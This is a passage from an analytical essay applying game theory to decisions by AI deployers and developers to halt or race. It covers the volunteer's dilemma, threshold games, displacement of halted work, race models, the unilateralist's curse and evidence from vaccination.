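Varian assumes that each extra unit of effort brings a smaller gain in reliability. Under the sum rule, each person finds more effort worthwhile only until the total reaches a certain level, so they contribute only what others haven't already. The person with the most to gain relative to the burden of effort does all the work, and everyone else free-rides. The result is the same under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody benefits from making more effort than the person who makes the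 least, so people match one another, at any level up to the most that the least motivated person will accept. Efforts are substitutes under the first two rules and complements under the weakest-link rule.

The effect of group size also depends on the rule. Under the sum rule, a larger group of identical people does no more work in total, even though more people would benefit. Under the weakest-link rule, identical people can reach the ideal level regardless of how many there are. But if the work is harder for some people than for others, a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very hard, and that person's low effort limits the result for everyone.

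Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in public goods should be smaller than usual under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found this pattern in the laboratory, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule, and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

The running example is close to the sum case, since the first of ten halts cuts the chance of an accident by 1.7 percentage points and the tenth cuts it by 2.0. At a much higher risk, it would be closer to the weakest-link case. If each system had a 50% chance of causing an accident, nine halts would still leave a 50% chance of one, and the tenth would remove it.

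A halt seldom works as a best shot, because switching off one company's system usually leaves the others running. Investigating a fault is a better example, because if ten companies suspect the same one, a single thorough investigation can serve them all, provided that whoever pays for it publishes the results.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) is relevant to who should pay for that investigation. It analyses games in which one volunteer can provide a benefit for everybody. Each person would rather leave the job to someone else, but would do it if sure that nobody else would. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

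If the players could agree on who volunteers, they would have an equilibrium with exactly one volunteer. If they can't, identical players may each volunteer with some probability. Let V be the benefit to each player when someone volunteers, c the loss from volunteering and n the number of players. Players will randomize only if volunteering and waiting leave them equally well off on average, which happens when the probability that none of the others volunteers equals c/V. Each player then volunteers with probability 1 − (c/V)^(1/(n − 1)), and at least one does with probability 1 − (c/V)^(n/(n − 1)).

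As the group grows, each player becomes less likely to volunteer, and the job becomes less likely to get done. Suppose a volunteer gives up half of the benefit that each player gets when the job is done. With two players, each volunteers half the time, and the job gets done 75% of the time. With ten, each volunteers about 7% of the time, and the job gets done only 54% of the time. Diekmann later noted that a larger group need not make the job less likely to get done if the players differ.

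People volunteer more often than the formula predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, ran the game once with 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each member of a group earned €10 if anyone volunteered, and volunteers paid €5 or €8. At the lower cost, 31% volunteered in groups of three. In groups of fifteen, 20% did, compared with the formula's prediction of about 5%. Every group of fifteen or more had at least one volunteer, while a third of the groups of three at the lower cost had none. Only one group of about a hundred played at each cost, so the evidence for very large groups is limited.

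*An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. This is mildly encouraging for a shared investigation, though a student deciding whether to give up €5 has much less at stake than a company deciding whether to spend millions and publish bad news about its own product.

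### When enough halts remove the danger

Some dangers may disappear once enough deployers have stopped. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) extends the volunteer's dilemma to cases where at least k people must volunteer. Volunteers suffer a loss even if too few others join them, and everyone suffers a larger loss when that happens.

Suppose ten AI trading systems can set off a market crash only when six or more are running. A halt costs its deployer 1, and the danger of a crash costs each deployer an expected 3. If exactly four others have halted, a fifth halt is worthwhile because it removes the danger. If fewer than four have halted, one more halt achieves nothing by itself, and if five or more have, it is unnecessary. Halts are therefore complements up to the fifth and substitutes after that. Either nobody halts or exactly five deployers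 do, and they may disagree about which five it should be.

This works only if the deployers know roughly where the threshold is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. The students could first propose a group target and announce their intended contributions, but neither was binding.

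In one version the students knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the others, after they had chosen, a computer drew the number at random from a range centred on 150. If the range is W chips wide, one more chip within it lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/W, so the chip is worth €15/W to its buyer. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back. Buying up to the safe level therefore makes sense for an individual only if W is below about 15.8, which makes the game an assurance game. With a wider range it is a prisoner's dilemma.

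| Chips needed | Outcome in ten groups | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it; six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One lowered its risk by 7% | 18% |

Players kept the same non-binding promises much more reliably in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, people still cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

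Players can also fail to coordinate in assurance games, especially when they can't talk. Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, tested a game like Kunreuther and Heal's with 95 students. In the basic version, seven players each received $0.30 a round and might lose $0.24 of it. Paying $0.04 lowered the risk, but was worth it on average only if at least five of the other six players also paid. Across all versions of the game, groups reached either equilibrium in only about 3% of the early rounds. Players tended to switch after a loss, whether or not switching made sense. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, also found widespread failure when players chose at the same moment, but players coordinated better when they could move one after another. This suggests that AI companies may find it easier to halt together if some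 publicly stop first.

### Four AI dangers

A fault, such as a malicious instruction, might spread from one bank's AI agent to another's. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds on Kunreuther and Heal's idea to argue that financial firms will spend too little on security, because each firm's weak protection also endangers other firms. Safeguards on agents that stay connected are complements, like luggage screening. Halts may be substitutes, because a bank that switches its agent off may no longer be able to catch the fault. As more banks switch off, it becomes safer for the rest to keep running, much as herd immunity protects people who skip a vaccine. Each bank would then prefer that the others stop, which makes the game closer to chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If the fault can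 damage a bank whose own agent is off, for example by corrupting payment records that all the banks share, halts become complements instead.

When many firms share a flawed model and one of them can find the flaw and warn the rest, they are in a volunteer's dilemma. The provider is the obvious volunteer because it can often repair or withdraw the model for all its customers, but it may not have enough reason to act. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the provider decides how much to invest in safety before the firms decide how much to add. Varian found that when efforts add up, the first to choose can sometimes leave the work to the other, and the system is then no more reliable than if both had chosen at once. A provider might likewise leave the work to its customers. If the model's weights are public, the firms have to stop one by one. Each halt removes only one target for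 attackers, so the game is closer to one in which efforts add up.

**An accident that discredits the whole industry** closely matches the running example, because companies that have halted lose public trust along with the rest. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the damage to each company is moderate and an assurance game if it is somewhat larger. This classification also depends on the example's assumption that trust can be lost only once, which makes a halt worth less when many others are running. If every accident did the same damage again, a halt would be worth the same whatever the others did, and with L at 55 each deployer would halt without any assurance. The game would also change if customers could tell careful companies from careless ones, because a company could then protect its own reputation by halting.

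**A danger that any single running system can cause.** If each system is very likely to cause a disaster, this is a weakest-link problem, and assurance matters over a far wider range of losses than in the running example. With a 50% risk per system, the ten deployers have two equilibria whenever each would lose between 2 and 1,024 in a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes something similar for two firms developing AI. In its "pacing" pattern, firms that are level with each other both pause as long as their technology is not too far ahead of safety. But both racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can. If the risk per system is only 2%, the game is closer to the sum, and at most levels of loss it is either a prisoner's dilemma or no dilemma at all.

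Disagreement about the risk is especially damaging in this last case. Nine deployers may believe that any running system is likely to end in disaster, while the tenth puts the risk at 0.1% and expects to lose 100 if disaster happens. Its expected loss from running is then 0.1, against earnings of 1, so it will keep running even if it is certain that the other nine have stopped.

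## What changes when rivals take over the work of whoever stops

So far, the running example has assumed that when a deployer halts its system, the work stops too. In practice, customers still want their invoices checked, and many will take the work to an AI system that is still running. This displacement can cancel the benefit of a halt or even reverse it. Economists who study climate policy call a similar problem leakage, where one country taxes its steelworks and production moves to another country, along with the pollution.

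### Displacement

Let s be the share of a halted system's work that moves to other AI systems. Let q′ be the hazard of doing all of that work there, meaning the chance that it causes an accident in the period. The halt removes a hazard of q and adds one of s·q′, so total hazard changes by about

−q + s·q′

In the running example, q is 0.02. If 80% of the halted deployer's work moves to systems where its hazard is 0.03, the halt changes the total hazard by −0.02 + 0.8 × 0.03 = +0.004. With the other nine deployers still running, the chance of an accident rises from 18.3% to 18.6%, whereas without displacement it would have fallen to 16.6%. A halt raises the risk whenever s is greater than q/q′, which is two thirds here.

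Displacement especially undermines partial agreements. Suppose that nine of the ten deployers halt and the other figures stay the same. The tenth takes on about seven times its usual work on top of its own, if it has the computing power, and the chance of an accident rises to 21.2%. If the tenth halts too, the chance falls to zero, provided that nobody outside the ten offers the same service. Displacement also gives the tenth a much stronger reason to stay out of the agreement. It would earn 8.2 and keep about 3.9 after its expected loss, compared with 0.60 without displacement.

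Anyone who argues that a halt would backfire therefore needs evidence on both numbers. Estimating s would mean following customers after a halt and measuring how much of their work went to a rival's AI system, and how much they postponed, did by hand or gave to an older model from the same company. The value of s will depend on how long the halt lasts. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that customers find it hard to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. That should keep s low in the first days. Over several months more customers will switch, and once they have, they may not come back.

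A rival's general reputation is weak evidence of q′, the hazard of its system. Results from the same outside tests on both systems would be better evidence, as would accident rates for the same kind of task. The deployer also needs to re-estimate its own hazard, q, because deployers often halt when they have just found something wrong. If a deployer learns that q is 0.06 rather than 0.02, and 80% of its work moves to systems with a hazard of 0.03, halting still lowers the total hazard by 0.036. If the fault lies in a model that its rivals also use, q′ equals q and the same halt removes a fifth of the hazard.

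Nobody appears to have published good measurements of either number for AI systems, which makes displacement a convenient excuse for not halting. Since s cannot be more than 1, a halt can raise the total only if the rivals are more dangerous than the deployer that halts. Each deployer judges this for itself and can easily assume that it is the careful one. If all ten deployers put their own hazard at 0.02 and everyone else's at 0.03, all ten will conclude that halting would make things worse, and they cannot all be right. Anthropic argued in 2026 that a lone pause would only change who was in the lead. That may be sound, but outsiders can't check it without such measurements.

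A deployer that sincerely believes rivals would take over its work if it stopped can do things that a deployer using this argument as an excuse would avoid. It can publish its test results and support a rule that stops its rivals as well. It can also be selective about growth, because serving customers who would otherwise have used no AI adds to the total hazard without displacing a rival's system.

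### When fear of disaster stops working

Displacement also weakens a deployer's incentive to halt to avoid its own losses. Suppose one rival is still operating and the displaced work is equally dangerous there. Without displacement, a deployer in the running example would halt voluntarily if it stood to lose more than about 51 in an accident. With 80% displacement, that threshold rises to about 255. If all the work moves to the rival, no potential loss is large enough to make the deployer halt, because an accident is just as likely whether it halts or not.

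*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025, turns this extreme case into a theory of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two players each decide when to deploy. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, in which case the system is worth V. The second mover gets a share S of that value and the first mover gets the rest. If deployment fails, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

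- first mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines include the same expected loss from disaster, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better than going second once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the first mover expects a net gain only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), and this threshold rises with D. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose.

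For example, let π be 0.8, I be 8, D be 100 and S be zero. A player prefers to go first once the system is worth 10, but deployment breaks even only at 35. At a value of 20, the first mover expects to lose 12 and the second mover expects to lose 20, so both rush. If D doubles to 200, the break-even value rises to 60 but the value that sets off the rush stays at 10, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone.

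In the same model, a player that thinks its own chance of success is higher than its rival's gains an extra D times the difference by going first, which the paper calls the "saviour premium". With D at 100, a player that rates itself at 0.8 and its rival at 0.7 gets a premium of 10. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy a system worth nothing to keep its rival from going first. In this model, the people who fear disaster most and trust their rivals least have the strongest reason to go first.

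The argument so far depends on comparing going first with going second. If neither player deploys, there is no disaster, so the size of D matters a great deal to anyone choosing between that outcome and a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes this third possibility. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe is harmful enough compared with the value of the prize, each state does best to pause whatever the other does. If it is less harmful, the states may be in an assurance game, or both may race. In another case, the leading state pauses and the trailing one races on, hoping to overtake it.

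The two papers differ mainly in what a player expects to happen if it holds back. The suicide region follows if the rival is certain to deploy anyway, which might be true a week before both systems are ready. It describes the years before that much less convincingly.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can respond to each other as they race to develop AI. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

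There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster may happen at any moment, and the hazard stays the same or grows as the firm moves further above. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. If both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β.

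The hazard changes as racing firms move away from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing forever from the threshold the same value as it has under the changing hazard. They then compare the effective hazard with two cut-offs.

The lower cut-off comes from comparing two racing firms with two that "pace", meaning they advance together at the speed of the threshold. Pacing firms' profits grow at g(α − β), so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to their growth. If the effective hazard is smaller than this gain, racing is worth the danger for both firms.

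The upper cut-off comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the threshold speed, it avoids the danger until the rival catches up. But it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth, and its rival's progress reduces its profits as before. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is greater than this.

| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | What can be an equilibrium |
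|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cut-offs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing only |

The numerical example lies in the middle row, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is exactly on the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has 0.10. If the rival will race whatever happens, racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader per unit of its current profit flow, while slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.3396. The leader therefore rejects the slowdown, though the difference is only about 1.5%. By the same formulas, two firms level on the threshold that paced forever would each get 0.40. The leader turns down a safer course because it expects its rival to use the time to catch up and then keep racing.

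Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, they fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to make pacing possible. Greater patience and higher risk also favor pacing.

In this model, rivals fully take over the work of a firm that pauses, but only after a delay. Only the more capable firm creates danger, so a pause by the follower removes none, and a pause by the leader removes it only until the follower catches up. A paused firm also keeps selling its existing product, which remains dangerous until safety research catches up if it is already above the threshold.

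Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between when a firm develops a capability in its laboratory and when it deploys that capability and its rival first sees it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond. Pacing fails at any lag if the effective hazard is low, and can survive any lag if the hazard is high. In the middle range, it survives only up to a certain lag. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the other figures stay the same, that limit is about 0.6 units of time. A firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead of 0.3, three times the lead in the example above.

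This is an argument for letting outsiders see a laboratory's unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator that works inside the firm, such as METR, which tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities. Firms could gain from admitting one, because each could then credibly promise to pace its development.

The model makes self-regulation easier than in the running example by including only two firms, each of which watches the other closely. But it also makes self-regulation harder by assuming that the firms count only their own lost profits. They would find it easier to pace themselves if they also cared about the public's losses.

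### Letting a rival go first

In the models so far, a firm that waits while its rival goes ahead gives something up. It may also learn whether the technology is safe while its rival bears the risk. Choi and colleagues model both effects. Two firms can each deploy an AI system now or wait for one period. A safe system earns 1 per period if its owner has the market to itself. An unsafe one always causes an accident as soon as a firm deploys it, and the firm can then withdraw it. A firm that waits can run private tests, which catch an unsafe system with some probability and never flag a safe one as unsafe. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market when a rival enters later.

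Suppose first that the tests are perfect, so no firm needs to learn from a rival. Suppose also that each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, that a firm with the whole market loses 1 in an accident, and that a first mover keeps 80% of the market. A firm that deploys alone expects to earn 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10 in the first period. Its head start gives it an extra 30% of the market in the second period, but only matters if both systems turn out to be safe, since otherwise there is no competition.

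If the two systems have nothing in common, both are safe about 20% of the time and the head start is worth 0.06, too little to justify deploying first alone. If the rival is also deploying now, the firms split the market and the expected loss, which falls to 0.05 each, so joining in becomes worthwhile. The firms may therefore both wait or both deploy, and the paper attributes the second outcome to "fear of missing out". If the two systems rest on the same technology, they are safe or unsafe together, so both are safe 45% of the time and the head start is worth 0.135. Each firm then deploys now whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited.

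So similar technology can make a race worse even when it tells the firms nothing. But if tests are imperfect, it also lets each firm learn from the other, and this can hold both of them back. Let the systems be identical, with a 60% chance of being unsafe and tests that catch an unsafe system 75% of the time. Let a first mover keep only 55% of the market. The formulas in the paper then give a firm these expected profits over the two periods:

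| | Rival deploys now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm deploys now** | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| **Firm waits** | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Waiting is better in both columns. If the rival deploys, a firm that waits learns whether its own system is safe without having to deploy it. Both firms therefore wait and get 0.07 each, although they would get 0.10 each if both deployed. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the running example, except that here the firms free-ride on each other's experiments and end up more cautious than they would like. If a first mover kept 80% of the market, both would deploy.

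"Too much caution" means only that the two firms make less money than they could. In the same example, if customers gain nothing beyond what they pay, society is better off when both firms wait if an accident does more than about 1.2 in total harm, of which the firms already bear 1. In the running example, an accident does 25 times as much harm as the deployer responsible suffers, and at that ratio free-riding on experiments would benefit the public.

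Choi and colleagues find that when gains and losses are equal in size, firms rush if the chance of an unsafe system is moderate, hold back if it is higher, and stay out in any case if it is higher still. Greater similarity between the systems usually makes both mistakes, rushing and holding back, more likely. The paper also finds that if the systems are unrelated and going first brings little advantage, a firm may hold back with nothing to learn from its rival, in the hope that the rival will fail and leave it the whole market.

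The same logic applies to a deployer considering whether to halt a system it already runs. If it halts while others continue, it can watch what happens to them and restart if all goes well. This private reason to halt weakens as others halt too, because fewer deployers are left to learn from, which makes halts strategic substitutes.

A deployer can learn about common faults by watching others use a system, but it would learn much less about rare disasters. In the model, one period of use shows whether the system is safe, because an unsafe system always fails at once. Suppose instead that a shared system is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 2% chance of causing an accident for each deployer that runs it for a period. After one deployer has run it for a period without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 50% to 49.5%. After ten have done so, it is still 45%.

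### When deployers judge the danger differently

A halt can also fail when every deployer cares about the public and none wants to free-ride. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants to take the step only if it does good overall, estimates its value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The most optimistic member therefore decides for the whole group, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

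If p is the chance that one member wrongly judges a harmful step to be good, the chance that at least one of N members takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In one example, the step's true value is −1 and members' errors in judging it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16%. The chance that at least one member takes the step is then about 50% with four members and 82% with ten.

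A general halt is what Bostrom and colleagues call a "spoiler" case, because any one deployer can ruin it by not taking part. Suppose all ten deployers ought to halt, and each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all ten halt is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that to 90%, each would have to judge correctly about 99% of the time.

One holdout does less damage in the running example than in their model, where a single actor brings about the whole harm. If nine of the ten deployers halt and nobody takes over their work, the chance of an accident falls from 18.3% to 2%. But if the holdout takes over 80% of their work at the same hazard per task, the chance is about 15%.

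The best-known remedy for disagreement is to pool information, but people who have seen the same evidence can still disagree. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member also consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour. Sensible bidders at an auction reason similarly, because the winner is often whoever overestimated the prize. In their example, a member of a group of four should act only if it estimates the value of acting at above about 1, instead of above zero. A simpler remedy is a majority vote that everyone obeys. If each of ten deployers judges correctly with probability 0.9, at least six will vote for the right course 99.8% of the time.

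Deferring to a group has a precedent. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975. A company losing customers every week would find it harder to wait for a vote than these scientists, who could resume their experiments a few months later.

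People seem to suffer from the unilateralist's curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants usually acted alone too readily. They did so less when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they were reluctant to bear sole responsibility for a bad outcome. This reluctance may help less with decisions to halt an AI system, because a deployer that leaves its system running may not feel that it has decided anything, and it will not bear the blame alone if others are running theirs too.

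*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw inherent in all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can avoid it, though they doubt people can do the necessary calculations. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against it. Like Ellsberg, a lone deployer that refuses to halt may be right.

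### Deployers that buy AI

A bank or a hospital that buys a finished system is in a different position from a laboratory racing to build one.

When a hospital switches off software that reads X-rays, its radiologists can read them instead, and few patients will go elsewhere. Displacement is then close to zero, unless the hospital immediately buys a similar product, which is its own decision. The risk from tired radiologists still counts in the sum. A bank that stops approving loans automatically may lose applicants to a competitor with faster software, so its s could be high. When a provider halts its system, s depends on its business customers. If they have already connected their products to a second supplier, most of the work could move within hours.

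The suicide region depends on most of the prize going to whoever is first. A hospital doesn't win the market for medicine by automating its appointments before other hospitals do. If the second mover in the earlier example gets 45% of the value instead of nothing, going first becomes attractive only when the system is worth 100. Deployment breaks even at about 64, so the region disappears. Buyers may still hurry for other reasons, such as fashion or an impatient board, but the way shared risk cancels out cannot explain their hurry.

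Fudenberg and Koh's model applies even less well to a buyer, because in it danger depends only on how capable the most advanced AI system is. The hazard in the equations would stay the same even if a thousand banks switched that system off. A bank can affect only the dangers that come from use, which depend on what the system has access to and how many transactions it handles. A buyer's lead is also short-lived when its competitors can buy the same product the next day.

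The model of waiting and learning suits buyers better. Hospitals that use the same product share its faults, and going first brings them little lasting advantage, so each has good reason to let another try it first. Choi and colleagues' result suggests that buyers will adopt slowly and may be quick to switch the product off when something looks wrong. But they can learn from one another only if they hear about failures. In the model, everyone sees a deployed system's fault by the end of the period, but a hospital that has had an embarrassing accident may keep quiet about it.

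The unilateralist's curse grows with the number of firms that buy a model. If a thousand firms run the same faulty model and each independently halts with probability 0.999, they all halt only 37% of the time. Their judgements are unlikely to be independent, though, since most will rely on the same warning from the provider. A shared warning helps if it is right, but if the provider misses the fault, all thousand firms may miss it too. If the provider withdraws the model, the firms no longer have to decide whether to halt, but the provider then has to consider where they will take their work.

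## What vaccination shows

Most of the evidence so far has come from models and games played for small sums of money. Vaccination provides evidence on a larger scale, because every year millions of parents decide whether to take a precaution that protects other people's children as well as their own, and health officials record their choices.

### Herd immunity

Epidemiologists write R0 for the number of people that one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, the same person infects only R0(1 − p) others. The disease dies out once that number drops below 1, which happens when p is greater than

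1 − 1/R0

This level is the herd immunity threshold. Ashby and Best explain in *Herd immunity* that transmission generally cannot continue above it, so even people with no immunity are fairly safe. The threshold is higher for more contagious diseases. Scientific American's *The Unforgiving Math That Stops Epidemics* gives measles an R0 of 12 to 18, so 92% to 95% of people must be immune, compared with about half for flu.

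Herd immunity is a public good because a town cannot withhold it from children whose parents refused the vaccine, and this also invites free-riding. Where 96% of children are already immune to measles, vaccinating one more child means a sore arm, an afternoon off work and a very small medical risk, in return for protection the child mostly has already. A parent who thinks only of that child might skip the vaccine, but if enough parents do, measles comes back.

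### The vaccination game

In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) worked out the consequences of this reasoning. They define r as the perceived risk of the vaccine divided by the perceived risk of catching the disease. If r is 0.1, parents think the vaccine is a tenth as dangerous as an infection. In their model, parents vaccinate if an unvaccinated child's chance of ever being infected is greater than r.

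Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues (2023), in *Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games*, set out the underlying model of the disease. With a perfect vaccine and coverage p below the threshold, an unvaccinated person's chance of infection is

1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))

This chance falls as coverage rises, and reaches zero at the threshold. Coverage settles where the chance equals r, because parents then have no reason to prefer either choice. Solving for p gives the equilibrium coverage:

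1 − 1/(R0(1 − r))

For a disease as contagious as measles, with an R0 of 15, the results are:

| Perceived risk of vaccine relative to infection (r) | Equilibrium coverage | Unvaccinated person's chance of infection | Share of each generation infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 93.3% (the threshold) | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1 | 92.6% | 10% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 50% | 6.7% |

The share infected always equals the gap between actual coverage and the threshold. Each extra vaccination therefore prevents one infection on average, and the population gains from vaccinating up to the threshold whenever r is below 1. But when r is 0.1, the last child vaccinated would have had only a 10% chance of catching the disease without the vaccine, so 90% of the benefit goes to other people. In the running example, others bear an even larger share, 96% of the harm from an accident.

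Free-riding lowers coverage only slightly as long as parents trust the vaccine. At r = 0.1 the drop is less than one percentage point, but that is enough to keep the disease in circulation. Chalub, Doutor and colleagues (2023), in *Social vs. individual age-dependent costs of imperfect vaccination*, conclude that voluntary vaccination will always stop just short of herd immunity unless there is an added reward or penalty.

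Fear does much more damage. If r rises above 0.933, nobody vaccinates, because an unvaccinated person's chance of infection is only 93.3% even when coverage is zero. Bauch and Earn found that a scare tends to reduce coverage more when the disease is more contagious, and that coverage is hard to restore even after the fear has largely gone. *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016), a review of such models, gives as a reason that the incentive to vaccinate weakens as coverage climbs back towards its equilibrium.

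With a perfect vaccine, vaccinations are strategic substitutes, but a flawed vaccine can make them complements over some range of coverage. Suppose that R0 is 15, r is 0.4 and the vaccine cuts the risk of infection at each moment by 90%. If nobody else vaccinates, the disease is so common that a vaccinated person still has a 58% chance of eventually catching it, against 93% for an unvaccinated person. That 35-point reduction is less than the 40 points needed to justify the vaccine. If everybody else vaccinates, the chances are 33% and 83%, and the 50-point reduction justifies it. By the formulas of Augsburger and colleagues, coverage tends towards zero if it starts below about 52% and towards 100% if it starts above. They suggest that a mandate may be needed to get a population past such a tipping point.

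Partial vaccination coverage can do harm. Chalub and colleagues note that rubella and chickenpox are usually mild in children but can be severe in adults, especially pregnant women. Moderate coverage slows the spread of a disease, so the people who catch it tend to be older, and the total harm may be greater than with no vaccination.

### Do people free-ride in experiments?

Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, tested the theory with 269 students at Rutgers University. They played 24 rounds in 29 groups of eight to ten. Each student started with 2,000 points, worth $10, and chose in every round whether to buy a flu vaccine for 20 or 60 points. An unvaccinated player who was infected lost 100 to 400 points. The vaccine halved both the risk of infection and the loss from it, and everyone's risk fell as more of the group bought it. After each round,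 the students saw how many others in their group had bought it.

Players bought the vaccine 53% of the time. They were 19 percentage points less likely to buy it if all the other players had bought it in the previous round than if none had. In the rounds with a high risk of infection, the estimated probability fell from 83% if none had bought it to 57% if all had. Players who had caught the flu earlier in the game were more likely to vaccinate.

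The students did free-ride, but much less than self-interest would predict. Once 90% of a group had bought the vaccine, an unvaccinated player had at most a 1% chance of infection and an expected loss of at most 4 points, while the vaccine cost at least 20. A purely selfish player who expected the others to repeat their choices would not have bought it.

Böhm, Betsch and Korn (2016), in *Selfish-rational non-vaccination*, ran a similar laboratory game in which both the disease and the vaccine carried risks. Their players also responded to the incentives that other people's choices created, which Böhm and colleagues took as evidence of strategic refusal, but psychological factors also mattered. One of these factors seems to be who benefits from the vaccination. *The willingness to vaccinate increases when vaccination protects others*, by Böhm, Meier and colleagues, reports a later version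 of the game with 297 participants. The odds that a player would vaccinate were 2.4 times as high when the unvaccinated could not get the vaccine as when they had refused it.

These games leave out most of the ways other people's choices influence us in ordinary life. If all the neighbours vaccinate, a parent may conclude that the vaccine is safe, or may not want to be the odd one out. Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2021), in *The importance of Social Norms against Strategic Effects*, tried to compare these influences with free-riding. After COVID-19 vaccines were announced but before distribution began, they surveyed 1,500 Americans about whether they planned to take the vaccine and how many others they thought would.

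In the survey, respondents who expected uptake to be 10 percentage points higher were, on average, 6.8 points more likely to plan on taking the vaccine, whereas free-riders should be less willing when they expect high uptake. The relationship was weaker at the highest levels of expected uptake, where herd immunity was most likely. Of those who expected uptake of 60% to 80%, 63% planned to take the vaccine, compared with 70% of those who expected more than 80%. Agranov and colleagues think there may be some free-riding at those levels, but not enough to outweigh the influence of other people's example.

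Agranov and colleagues also told respondents to suppose that at least 60% of medical experts, or in another version 90%, would take the vaccine themselves. Planned uptake rose by only four or five points, and the two versions had much the same effect. If respondents were treating others' choices as evidence that the vaccine was safe, the 90% version should have persuaded them more. The researchers therefore attribute most of the pattern to social norms.

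This evidence is weaker than it may look, because people often assume that others think as they do, which could produce the same correlation without any influence. Agranov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish cause and effect. Moehring, Collis and colleagues partly fill this gap with a randomised experiment in *Providing normative information increases intentions to accept a COVID-19 vaccine*, which found that people became more willing to accept a vaccine when they learned how many others would. Both studies measured intentions, though, and people who say they will get vaccinated may not do so.

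### When the vaccine does nothing for the child

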